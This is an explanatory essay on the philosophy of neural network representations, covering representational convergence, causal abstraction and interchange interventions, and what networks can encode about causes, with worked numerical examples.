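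In *On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning* (2023), David Watson argues that clustering algorithms give scientists data-driven tools for discovering natural kinds, but warns against relying on them uncritically. One way to check a cluster is to see whether it predicts properties that weren't in the data. If an algorithm clustered animals by their photographs, a biologist could compare the clusters with the animals' DNA. A cluster of dolphins and sharks would not match the DNA, although it might predict swimming speed well.

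### Model categories and human ones

A model's categories are easier to compare with people's than with divisions in nature. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) compared language models' categories with human ones, using data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how well items such as "robin" fit categories such as "bird". The combined data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each model, the researchers used an algorithm to sort the vectors for the items' names into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how much the clusters overlapped with those categories.

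The clusters matched the human categories well above chance in every family of models, and BERT did as well as some far larger models. The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the similarity between an item's vector and the vector for its category's name correlated only weakly with such judgements.

Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories on how well it balanced simplicity against loss of detail, and the models' clusters were more efficient than people's categories. They conclude that models favour compression while people keep distinctions that are useful in context. That conclusion depends heavily on the measure, which defines loss of detail as the spread of vectors within a group. The clustering algorithm is designed to keep this spread small, so the human categories start at a disadvantage.

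A close match between a model's categories and human ones would not show that either matches divisions in nature. Before learning some zoology, many people would have classed dolphins as fish, and a model that did the same would also have been wrong.

### The argument from convergence

The best-known argument for realism about networks' categories rests on the claim that networks with different designs learn similar ones. If networks only invented useful groupings, we might expect different designs to produce different groupings.

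1. Networks with different architectures, training tasks and data represent things more alike as they become more capable.
2. The way researchers measure likeness doesn't explain this, and neither do the data or designs the networks share.
3. The networks' data all come from one world, and modelling that world accurately would make the networks alike.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the claim that the structure neural networks share probably reflects the structure of the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and they compare this idea to the view that science is converging on the truth.

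Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer to choose from. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger ones. However, a shared preference for simplicity would make networks alike even if the world were not simple, so this reason supports realism less than the other two do.

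To measure likeness, they compare neighbours. They pass the same items through two networks, find each item's k nearest neighbours in each network, and work out the share that the two lists have in common:

score = average over items of (shared neighbours ÷ k)

Suppose k is 2. The dolphin's nearest neighbours are the shark and the whale in an image network, and the whale and the seal in a language model. The two lists share one neighbour out of two, so the dolphin contributes 0.5. The score is 1 if the two lists match for every item.

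Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks by how closely they matched on the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks matched each other more closely. They then compared language models with image networks, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Each language model was given the captions and each image network the pictures, and the score came from the best-matching pair of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks.

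The highest scores were only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. A score of 0.16 means that the two networks shared, on average, about 1.6 of ten neighbours. This is far above chance, since the expected score for two unrelated layers is k ÷ (n − 1), or 10 ÷ 1,023, which is about 0.01.

### What is left after correction

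The trend also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues report that they first used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and found only a very weak trend. They preferred a nearest-neighbour measure partly because the exact degree of difference between very dissimilar things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a fair reason, but choosing a measure after seeing the results weakens the evidence.

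*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a larger network can look more like others by accident. If a layer has many units relative to the number of test items, measures such as CKA show some similarity even between unrelated activations. A network with more layers also gives researchers more pairs of layers to search for a match, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs even when all the scores are due to chance.

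To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took a threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceeded, and calculated

corrected score = (observed − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Any score at or below the threshold counts as 0. For example, with an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.2.

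Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another measure of overall geometry fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They found the same contrast when they compared language models with networks trained on video, provided that the video networks were large enough.

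They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because having the same overall geometry would guarantee having the same neighbours, but not vice versa. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that, from the start, the theoretical argument for the Platonic hypothesis implied that distances agree, while the main measure ignored them.

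*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared CKA with the neighbour score. CKA covers the whole set of items, and it also uses exact similarity values. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole set without using exact values. This measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each network, then counts the links the two networks share. After the same correction, agreement on these links also generally rose with the models' ability, so the convergence isn't limited to close neighbours.

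They then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the networks:

weight = exp(−|log(length in one ÷ length in the other)| ÷ τ)

If the dolphin is 0.2 from the whale in one network and 0.3 in the other, the link between them has a weight of 0.67 at τ = 1 but almost zero at τ = 0.01. As τ fell, agreement dropped and the trend flattened. At the strictest setting, 0.0001, distances that differ by 1% count as not matching at all, and independently trained networks would be unlikely to pass that test. The results at stricter settings therefore count against an exact shared geometry, but the networks could still share a rough one.

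These findings fit structural realism better than realism about kinds, because the networks converge on a set of relations. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued, against Bertrand Russell, that a claim about structure alone is almost empty, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit any structure. This objection to structural realism doesn't apply here, because both tests compare particular items. Two networks match only if the dolphin has the same neighbours in each, so rearranging the animals in one would destroy the match.

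### Shared data and shared design

Even with a corrected measure, the networks may agree because of how people built and trained them. Many of the networks had similar architectures, which weakens the evidence that they agree regardless of architecture. Of the 78 image networks, 61 were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and 49 of those differed only in their training images. In the comparison between pictures and captions, every network was a transformer.

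Some of the other evidence doesn't depend on architecture. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, using 300,000 pairs of pixels and no neural network. These counts imply an arrangement of colours that roughly matches both the arrangement in two language models and people's judgements of which colours are alike. But colour is a poor example for a realist, because cameras record it in three channels designed for human eyes, so the match may reflect our eyes as much as the world.

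Image networks and language models may agree partly because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. CLIP, an image network trained on pictures with their captions, agreed with language models more than the other image networks did, and it agreed less after further training on image labels. Learning from text can therefore increase agreement. Other image networks in the comparison had never received text, but people had still chosen what to photograph. If people like both to photograph and to write about dolphins leaping beside boats, networks trained on the pictures and networks trained on the writing will agree about dolphins. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since researchers often try to build systems that reason like people.

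This seems the most serious rival explanation, because none of these experiments distinguishes divisions in the world from divisions in the human record of it. A better test might compare language models with a network trained on recordings from unattended instruments, such as underwater microphones.

Convergence may also be less likely for some abilities than for others. Futrell and Mahowald discuss the linguist Philip Resnik's example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Two systems can succeed at the same task by different means, and counting the fish each animal caught wouldn't reveal the difference.

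### What the networks would be converging on

Even if the networks do converge because of the world, it is still unclear what they converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data, but calls the Platonic claim unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, but a distribution is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

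Huh and colleagues do offer one candidate for the endpoint. They imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. If it does this perfectly, the similarity between its vectors for a and b will be, apart from a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

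P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b. If 1 observation in 100 is of a dolphin, 1 in 10 is of a boat, and 1 nearby pair in 200 is a dolphin and a boat, the pair occurs five times as often as it would by chance, and K is log 5, or about 1.6. Each event has one picture and one description, so the frequencies are the same for pictures and text, and both networks learn the same similarities.

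Real captions leave things out, and pictures can't show everything that text can express. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which would be hard to photograph. They found that longer, more detailed captions improved agreement between language and image networks, as the argument predicts.

For a realist about natural kinds, the main difficulty is that K measures which things occur together. Even in the idealised world, a perfect network would put dolphins closer to boats than to cows. Those similarities would be facts about the world, but they wouldn't be the divisions biologists look for. A language model might still group dolphins with mammals, but it would have learned that classification from what biologists have written.

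Agreement between networks doesn't show what their representations are about, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't solve the disjunction problem, a version of the earlier puzzle about whether a detector stands for cows or for grass. Two networks could place the same inputs close together and both be wrong about the same animals.

Some research tools also assume the conclusion of the convergence argument. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts implicitly assume that all the data come from a single hidden space. A shared space produced by such a method is therefore only weak evidence that the networks had one.

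### What researchers seem to believe

For a 2025 survey, Culcu searched four databases and found 27 papers. Screening reduced these to 10, and a full reading to 5. Culcu, the only coder, classed none of the five as realist. Culcu classed three as structural idealist, one as "eliminative", meaning that it treated only structures as real, and one as "non-eliminative", meaning that it also accepted objects but defined them by their place in a structure.

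Culcu's survey concludes from five papers that machine learning has "overwhelmingly" adopted the view that networks construct useful representations rather than discover truths. Five papers are too few to support that conclusion. Even if 45% of all such papers were realist, a random sample of five would contain no realist paper about one time in twenty. The sample also wasn't random, because Culcu included only highly cited papers.

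The coding is also open to question, so the survey is more useful for its definitions than for its count. In Culcu's detailed example, Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the main evidence that Lipton treats structure as imposed is a passage about why people want interpretations, not about where a network's learned structure comes from. The paper by Huh and colleagues, which defends something close to realism, is not among the five.

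### A structuralist reading of identifiability

Identifiability theory studies when the available evidence is enough to recover the hidden variables behind a dataset, up to harmless differences such as their order and scale. Its theorems usually assume that a set of true variables exists, which seems to be a realist assumption. For animal photographs, these variables might include the animal's shape, its colouring and the light.

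Joshi and colleagues suggest a more modest reading, in which a theorem recovers an equivalence class, meaning a set of descriptions that we can't tell apart with the available evidence, so we learn what those descriptions have in common. They compare this to describing the same geometric figure in Cartesian or polar coordinates. On their reading, the "true" variables are only reference points for stating the theorem, and identifiability concerns which structure we can reliably recover, not which entities exist.

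On this reading, the result depends on what an investigator can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, photographs may not distinguish a resemblance due to shared ancestry from one due to a shared way of life, but DNA can.

The investigator also decides what a method looks for, such as factors that are statistically independent or factors that change between paired examples. Joshi and colleagues treat such assumptions as a specification of which features are interesting, not as claims about ultimate reality. On this view, two methods could divide the same animals differently without either being wrong, which is close to the view that structure is imposed.

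One objection to the structuralist reading is that, under the strongest theorems, we can recover more than relations. If the evidence fixes the variables except for their scales and the order in which we list them, it determines which quantities there are. We can state a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but nobody concludes from this that we know only relations and not temperature. The structuralist reading works better when the evidence leaves more freedom, for example when any rotation of the variables would fit equally well.

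The filings raise a further difficulty, because one of them was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet near it. The investigator's tools limited what could be known but not what was there. Joshi and colleagues can accept this, since they describe their reading as agnostic about deeper ontological questions. But then a realist and an idealist could both accept every theorem and still disagree about whether dolphins belong in the same category as cows.

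## Causal structure inside a network

Suppose the hospital's network has a feature that tracks whether a patient took aspirin, and that raising its activation makes the network predict recovery. The feature causes the prediction, but the network may not represent aspirin as a cause of recovery, because it could be using aspirin only as a sign of a mild headache.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) analyses a language model as a causal system, studying how its layers affect one another and its output. It explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data. Evidence about causes inside a network is harder to interpret than it looks, even though an experimenter can read and change every number in the network.

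### Moving a number between two runs

A network is already a causal model in a trivial sense, because each activation is a function of earlier ones. That model has far too many variables to explain anything, so researchers look for a simpler one with a few named variables. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the simpler model matches the network under corresponding interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

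τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simpler model, and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables, τ translates the network's values into the simpler model's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. For every intervention in a chosen set, intervening on the network and translating the resulting values must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simpler model with it.

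Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which give part of a network the activations it had on a different input. A 2022 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog explains them with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that one neuron in its middle layer holds S. The test has five steps.

1. Work through the hypothesis by hand. For (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15.
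2. Put the second S into the first calculation, which gives 9 + 3 = 12. This is the prediction.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the neuron's activation.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the neuron with the recorded number, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the output with 12.

If the middle layer is h = (x + y, z), the first run gives (3, 3), the swap changes it to (9, 3), and the output is 12. An output of 6 would have meant the neuron made no difference here, and 15 would have suggested it encoded the whole sum.

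A single match is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. A network can do its task perfectly and still score badly on this measure. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a network that responds to edited images just as a set of candidate models predicts. All the candidates also predict that flipping a certain internal bit will change the network's output, but it does not.

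A high score lets us predict and control what the network does when S changes, but it doesn't show that the network adds x and y before adding z. Suppose another network has a middle layer that copies the inputs, h = (x, y, z), and an output neuron that adds all three at once. If we treat the first two neurons as S and swap both, h becomes (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12, as predicted. But the rival hypothesis that the network first computes y + z also passes. Swapping the last two neurons gives h = (1, 5, 6) and an output of 12, which matches the predicted 1 + 11. Both hypotheses pass on every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither x + y nor y + z as an intermediate step.

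### When any mapping is allowed

In trained networks, a variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron or a distinct group of neurons. The usual method for finding it, distributed alignment search, learns new coordinates for a layer's activations, typically by rotating the axes, and looks for coordinates that behave like the variable when their values are swapped between inputs. Geiger and colleagues tested a network that classifies whether the objects match in both of two pairs or differ in both. They report that no group of neurons represented whether the first pair matched, but that they could find such a variable by rotating the axes.

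It is less clear how much redescription to allow. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem about physical objects in 1988 and 1992, arguing that on a loose enough standard almost anything implements any computation, because we can label its successive states to match the program's. Many philosophers replied that an implementation must also get the counterfactuals right, so that changing a state has the effect the program predicts. Causal abstraction meets that demand. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

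- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets a mapping identify the input from its activations, and the third lets it set activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts after a swap. The mapping can therefore work like an enormous lookup table, and the algorithm's structure may come from that table rather than the network.

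The adder with h = (x + y, z) violates the second condition, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce (3, 3). No mapping could recover y + z from that layer, since y + z is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. Language models seem to discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

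Their experiments suggest that such mappings are often learnable too. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs of objects and tested two sensible algorithms. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a more flexible, nonlinear mapping, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even on a network with random weights.

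The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the larger models learned the task. But a nonlinear mapping matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy on random-weight versions of every size, and with somewhat lower accuracy on the trained versions of the two smallest models. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in these experiments the mapping also worked on networks that could not.

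The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that were absent from its training sentences, it failed. For one algorithm in the first task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping they tried, apparently because even the nonlinear one was too weak. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear mappings but say they can't give a principled reason for preferring them.

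### Which mappings should count

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and see value even in a contrived mapping, because it gives an experimenter a method for controlling the network through the algorithm's variables, one at a time. On a popular view of causal explanation, a good explanation provides such a method. If the goal is only to explain one fixed and fully specified behaviour, they are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm.

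We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If our explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A mapping that works only on the inputs used to find it doesn't support predictions about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore suggest favouring mappings whose variables are "native" to how the system works, so that new inputs will set the same variables correctly. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

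This deals well with the names that the Pythia mapping couldn't handle. It also makes implementation a matter of degree, because a mapping may extend to new names but not to new sentence structures, and the answer then depends on which extensions people care about. "Native" is close to what we wanted to define. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system, so they don't offer linearity as a general rule.

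### Linear mappings can mislead too

A third adder shows that a simple mapping from a variable to a neuron doesn't guarantee that the neuron affects the output. Its middle layer is h = (x + y, x + y + z), and its output copies the second neuron, so the first has no effect. The layer is (3, 6) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (9, 15) for (4, 5, 6). If we replace only the 3 in the first layer with the 9 from the second, we get (9, 6) and the output stays at 6, so the hypothesis about S fails.

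We can also describe the same layer by two other numbers, S (the first neuron's activation) and the remainder (the second neuron's activation minus the first's). In the first run, both are 3. Setting S to 9 and keeping the remainder at 3 gives activations of (9, 12) and an output of 12. The swap succeeds for every pair of inputs, and the mapping uses only subtraction. But it works only because it passes the change in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, on to the second, which determines it. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit built this way and acknowledge the strong intuition that it doesn't implement the algorithm. Testing more numbers wouldn't expose the problem, but a new kind of input might, for example if numbers written as words reached the second neuron but not the first.

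Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found similar cases in language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper proves that if the separation is clear enough, a reversible linear mapping can always join the two directions so that the property seems to control the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

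In one experiment, researchers invented a grammatical rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They then trained a mapping on a Pythia model with a billion weights. Swapping the "gender" variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made the model favour "are" over "is", although the model doesn't follow this rule when it runs normally.

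The second experiment is more worrying because it tested an explanation that researchers had plausibly proposed, whereas nobody would have proposed the rule in the first. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the proposal was that it has a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64 = 91, the 7 and 4 produce a carry. If the model has this variable, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. Deleting the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently still add almost as well without the supposed carry variable.

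They also examined where activations lie before any swap. In a control experiment on real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model prefers plural verbs. In the two parasitic cases, both groups of inputs lay in a neutral region, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. This is a useful check on a successful swap because it tests whether the network's activations ever have the same effect without intervention.

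### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may also pass the tests for several explanations at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They chose a task small enough to check every possibility. A logic circuit can compute XOR as "either, but not both", as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and in many other ways.

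The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every answer correctly when everything else was deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

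No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms.

These counts overstate the disagreement because the same algorithm in different neurons appears as two explanations. The full network also may not rely on a circuit that works in isolation. But many of the readings assign different gates to the same neuron, and if it is an OR gate in one reading and an AND gate in another, the network's categories differ between the two. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

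Tiny networks trained on tiny tasks may allow unusually many explanations of how they work. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. They also found 3,209 circuits in the final layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. An exhaustive search is impossible for language models, so we don't know how far the problem of multiple explanations extends.

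Networks trained separately on the same task also differ in causal structure. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares 30 networks that all tell odd counts from even ones with perfect accuracy. For each network, it finds the smallest group of units whose values can be replaced with those from another input to make the output follow that input at least 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

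### Causes that hide one another

Deleting part of a network to see whether the output changes relies on a counterfactual theory of causation. In the philosopher David Lewis's well-known version, an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without the cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers have adopted this theory along with two of its well-known difficulties.

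One arises when several causes are each sufficient. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it breaks. It would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so it depends on neither. A network can do the same with three neurons:

b = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

When a₁ and a₂ are both 1, b is 1. Deleting either one alone leaves b at 1, so an experimenter who tests one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. Andreas and Günther (2022) describe the usual fix, which is to test each cause while the other is absent. When a₂ is 0, deleting a₁ changes b from 1 to 0.

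Testing neurons together takes a lot of computation if nobody knows which ones to pair. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three. Mueller also recommends running the test in reverse, by switching neurons on in a run where they were off. In the small circuit this works without pairing, because turning on either neuron alone raises b from 0 to 1. He concedes that nobody had yet shown this kind of redundancy in a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect.

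There is better evidence for the compensation that Hu and colleagues warn about, in which a later part seems to take over only when an earlier one fails. McGrath and colleagues gave a language model with 7 billion weights factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on other prompts. In one example, when they replaced layer 18's output, layer 20's contribution grew and made up for part of what was lost. Engineers sometimes disable random parts of a network during training, which would encourage backups, but this model was not trained that way.

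Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when a later neuron appears to compensate for a deleted one, no backup mechanism has switched on. Suppose an early neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 3 for every 10 it receives. The total is 7. If we delete the early neuron, both contributions become 0 and the total falls by 7 instead of 10. The later neuron appears to have made up for 3 points of the damage, but it responds to its input by the same rule as before.

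To distinguish the two accounts, they changed the early signal by degrees. A backup should stay at its resting level until the signal falls far enough and then rise, while a counterweight should respond in proportion all along. They express the second possibility as

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later part's contribution, and λ is the strength of the early signal, from 1 (its normal value) to −1 (its value on the opposite input). The later part is a counterweight if γ, the slope of E against λ, is negative. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response fairly well at other strengths.

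Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they claim a straight-line relationship only within the signal's normal range. This doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere. But the two accounts give a later part different roles in the undisturbed network, where a backup does nothing and a counterweight already pushes against the answer. A simple deletion can't distinguish them. Compensation also weakens the deletion test on Llama's supposed carry variable. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for its deletion, though they still regard the small loss as strong evidence.

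### Dependence along a chain

Mueller's other difficulty is that dependence need not pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. In symbols, let a be 1 if there is a boulder, b be 1 if the hiker ducks, and c be 1 if the hiker survives:

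b = a

c = 1 − a × (1 − b)

When there is a boulder, a, b and c are all 1. Forcing b to 0 makes c 0. Setting a to 0 also makes b 0, but c stays at 1 because there is no boulder to duck.

Mueller expects this to be common in networks, where an early neuron can affect the output along many paths whose effects may cancel. The exception is a bottleneck through which all the information must pass. Many methods for finding circuits keep a part only if changing it changes the output, so they can leave out the early steps that build a later feature.

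Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, which can continue a numbered list. Marks and colleagues had traced the parts of the model that affected its prediction, and one was a feature for "the next item in a series", with nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of the model's prediction. He found features for particular numbers in the first layer, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. A researcher who looked only at effects on the output would not have found the category "increasing sequence" in the model's circuit. Mueller also found a feature for citation numbers in square brackets, which may be there because the test texts contain many citations.

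## What a network can encode about causes in the world

Experiments on activations can't show whether the hospital's network represents aspirin as a cause of recovery, because that depends on what the network encodes about patients. If training gave a network no way to distinguish real causes from other explanations of the data, it can encode the real causes only by luck. It therefore matters which explanations each kind of training data can rule out.

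### Equations for diet and blood pressure

Besides an equation for each variable, a structural causal model has a probability distribution over its unobserved background factors. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, give an invented example in which D is 1 for people who eat a lot of vegetables and B is 1 for people with high blood pressure. Its equations have the form

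D = f(U₁, U₂)

B = g(D, U₂, U₃)

The background factor U₂ appears in both equations, so it is a confounder, an unobserved factor that affects both variables. Ethnicity might be such a factor. In the example, nobody with the confounder eats the vegetable diet, and the confounder tends to raise blood pressure.

To work out what would happen if everyone ate the diet, we replace the equation for D with D = 1, leave the equation for B alone, and recalculate. This gives P(B = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.469. Among people who already eat the diet, the proportion with high blood pressure is only 0.375. The numbers differ because the intervention also puts people with the confounder on the diet.

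### Four networks that fit one table

Now suppose that we don't know the equations and have only a survey of 256 people:

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Other diet (D = 0) | 34 | 78 |
| Vegetable diet (D = 1) | 90 | 54 |

If diet affects blood pressure and there is no confounder, the people who already eat vegetables show what would happen to everyone else. If everyone ate vegetables, 54 in 144 would have high blood pressure, or 0.375. But perhaps blood pressure affects diet, because people with high readings change what they eat. Changing everyone's diet would then not affect their blood pressure, and the proportion would stay at 132 in 256, or 0.516.

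Xia and colleagues built small neural networks that reproduce the table in each of these ways. One network picks a diet at random and then picks a blood pressure that depends on it, while another picks the blood pressure first. They built two more with a confounder, chosen to make the proportion with high blood pressure on the diet as high or as low as the table allows. From the networks' equations, we can calculate what each one implies about changing everyone's diet:

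| Model | High blood pressure if nobody eats the diet | High blood pressure if everybody does | Effect of the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, no confounder | 69.6% | 37.5% | Helps |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% | 51.6% | None |
| Confounder, highest possible result | 30.5% | 64.8% | Harms |
| Confounder, lowest possible result | 30.5% | 21.1% | Helps |
| The true equations | 65.6% | 46.9% | Helps |

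The range is this wide because 112 of the 256 people never ate the diet, and the survey doesn't show what it would have done to them. If none of them would have had high blood pressure on it, the total would be the 54 known cases, or 21.1%. If all of them would have, the total would be 166, or 64.8%. Surveying more people in the same way wouldn't narrow the range.

An ordinary network trained on this survey to predict blood pressure from diet would output 0.375 for the vegetable diet, whichever model was true. That prediction is right for someone observed eating vegetables, but for someone whose doctor prescribes them, it is right in only one of the five cases. The same limitation applies to the hospital's network and aspirin if the network learned only from records of what patients chose to take.

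### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2020, implies that the diet survey is a typical case. Xia and colleagues prove a version for neural networks. For almost every structural causal model, there is a network that agrees with it on every question about association but disagrees on some question about intervention. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a causal model picked at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* that a similar gap separates interventions from counterfactuals.

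A larger network wouldn't help. Xia and colleagues also prove that networks can represent any structural causal model with finitely many possible values and match it on all three rungs of the ladder. They built one that matches the true equations for diet and blood pressure exactly, but they needed those equations to build it. Training on the survey alone would not favor that network over the other four.

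Further assumptions can close the gap. A neural causal model is a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose background factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers supply a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph determines which variables each network receives as inputs and which networks share a random number to represent a confounder.

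Suppose a doctor tells us that diet affects blood pressure and that a confounder may affect both. This rules out the network in which blood pressure affects diet, but the other three remain, so we still can't tell whether vegetables help. Xia and colleagues then add sodium intake to the survey, along with two assumptions: that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium, and that the confounder doesn't affect sodium directly. These are enough to fix the answer:

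1. Among people on the vegetable diet, 25% have a high sodium intake. The confounder doesn't affect sodium directly, so this would also be the proportion if everyone ate the diet.
2. High blood pressure occurs in 75% of people with high sodium, whichever diet they eat.
3. With low sodium, it occurs in 53.6% of people on the other diet and 25% of people on the vegetable diet. Weighting these figures by the number of people on each diet gives 37.5%.
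4. If everyone ate the diet, the proportion with high blood pressure would be 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.375, which is 0.469, as in the true equations.

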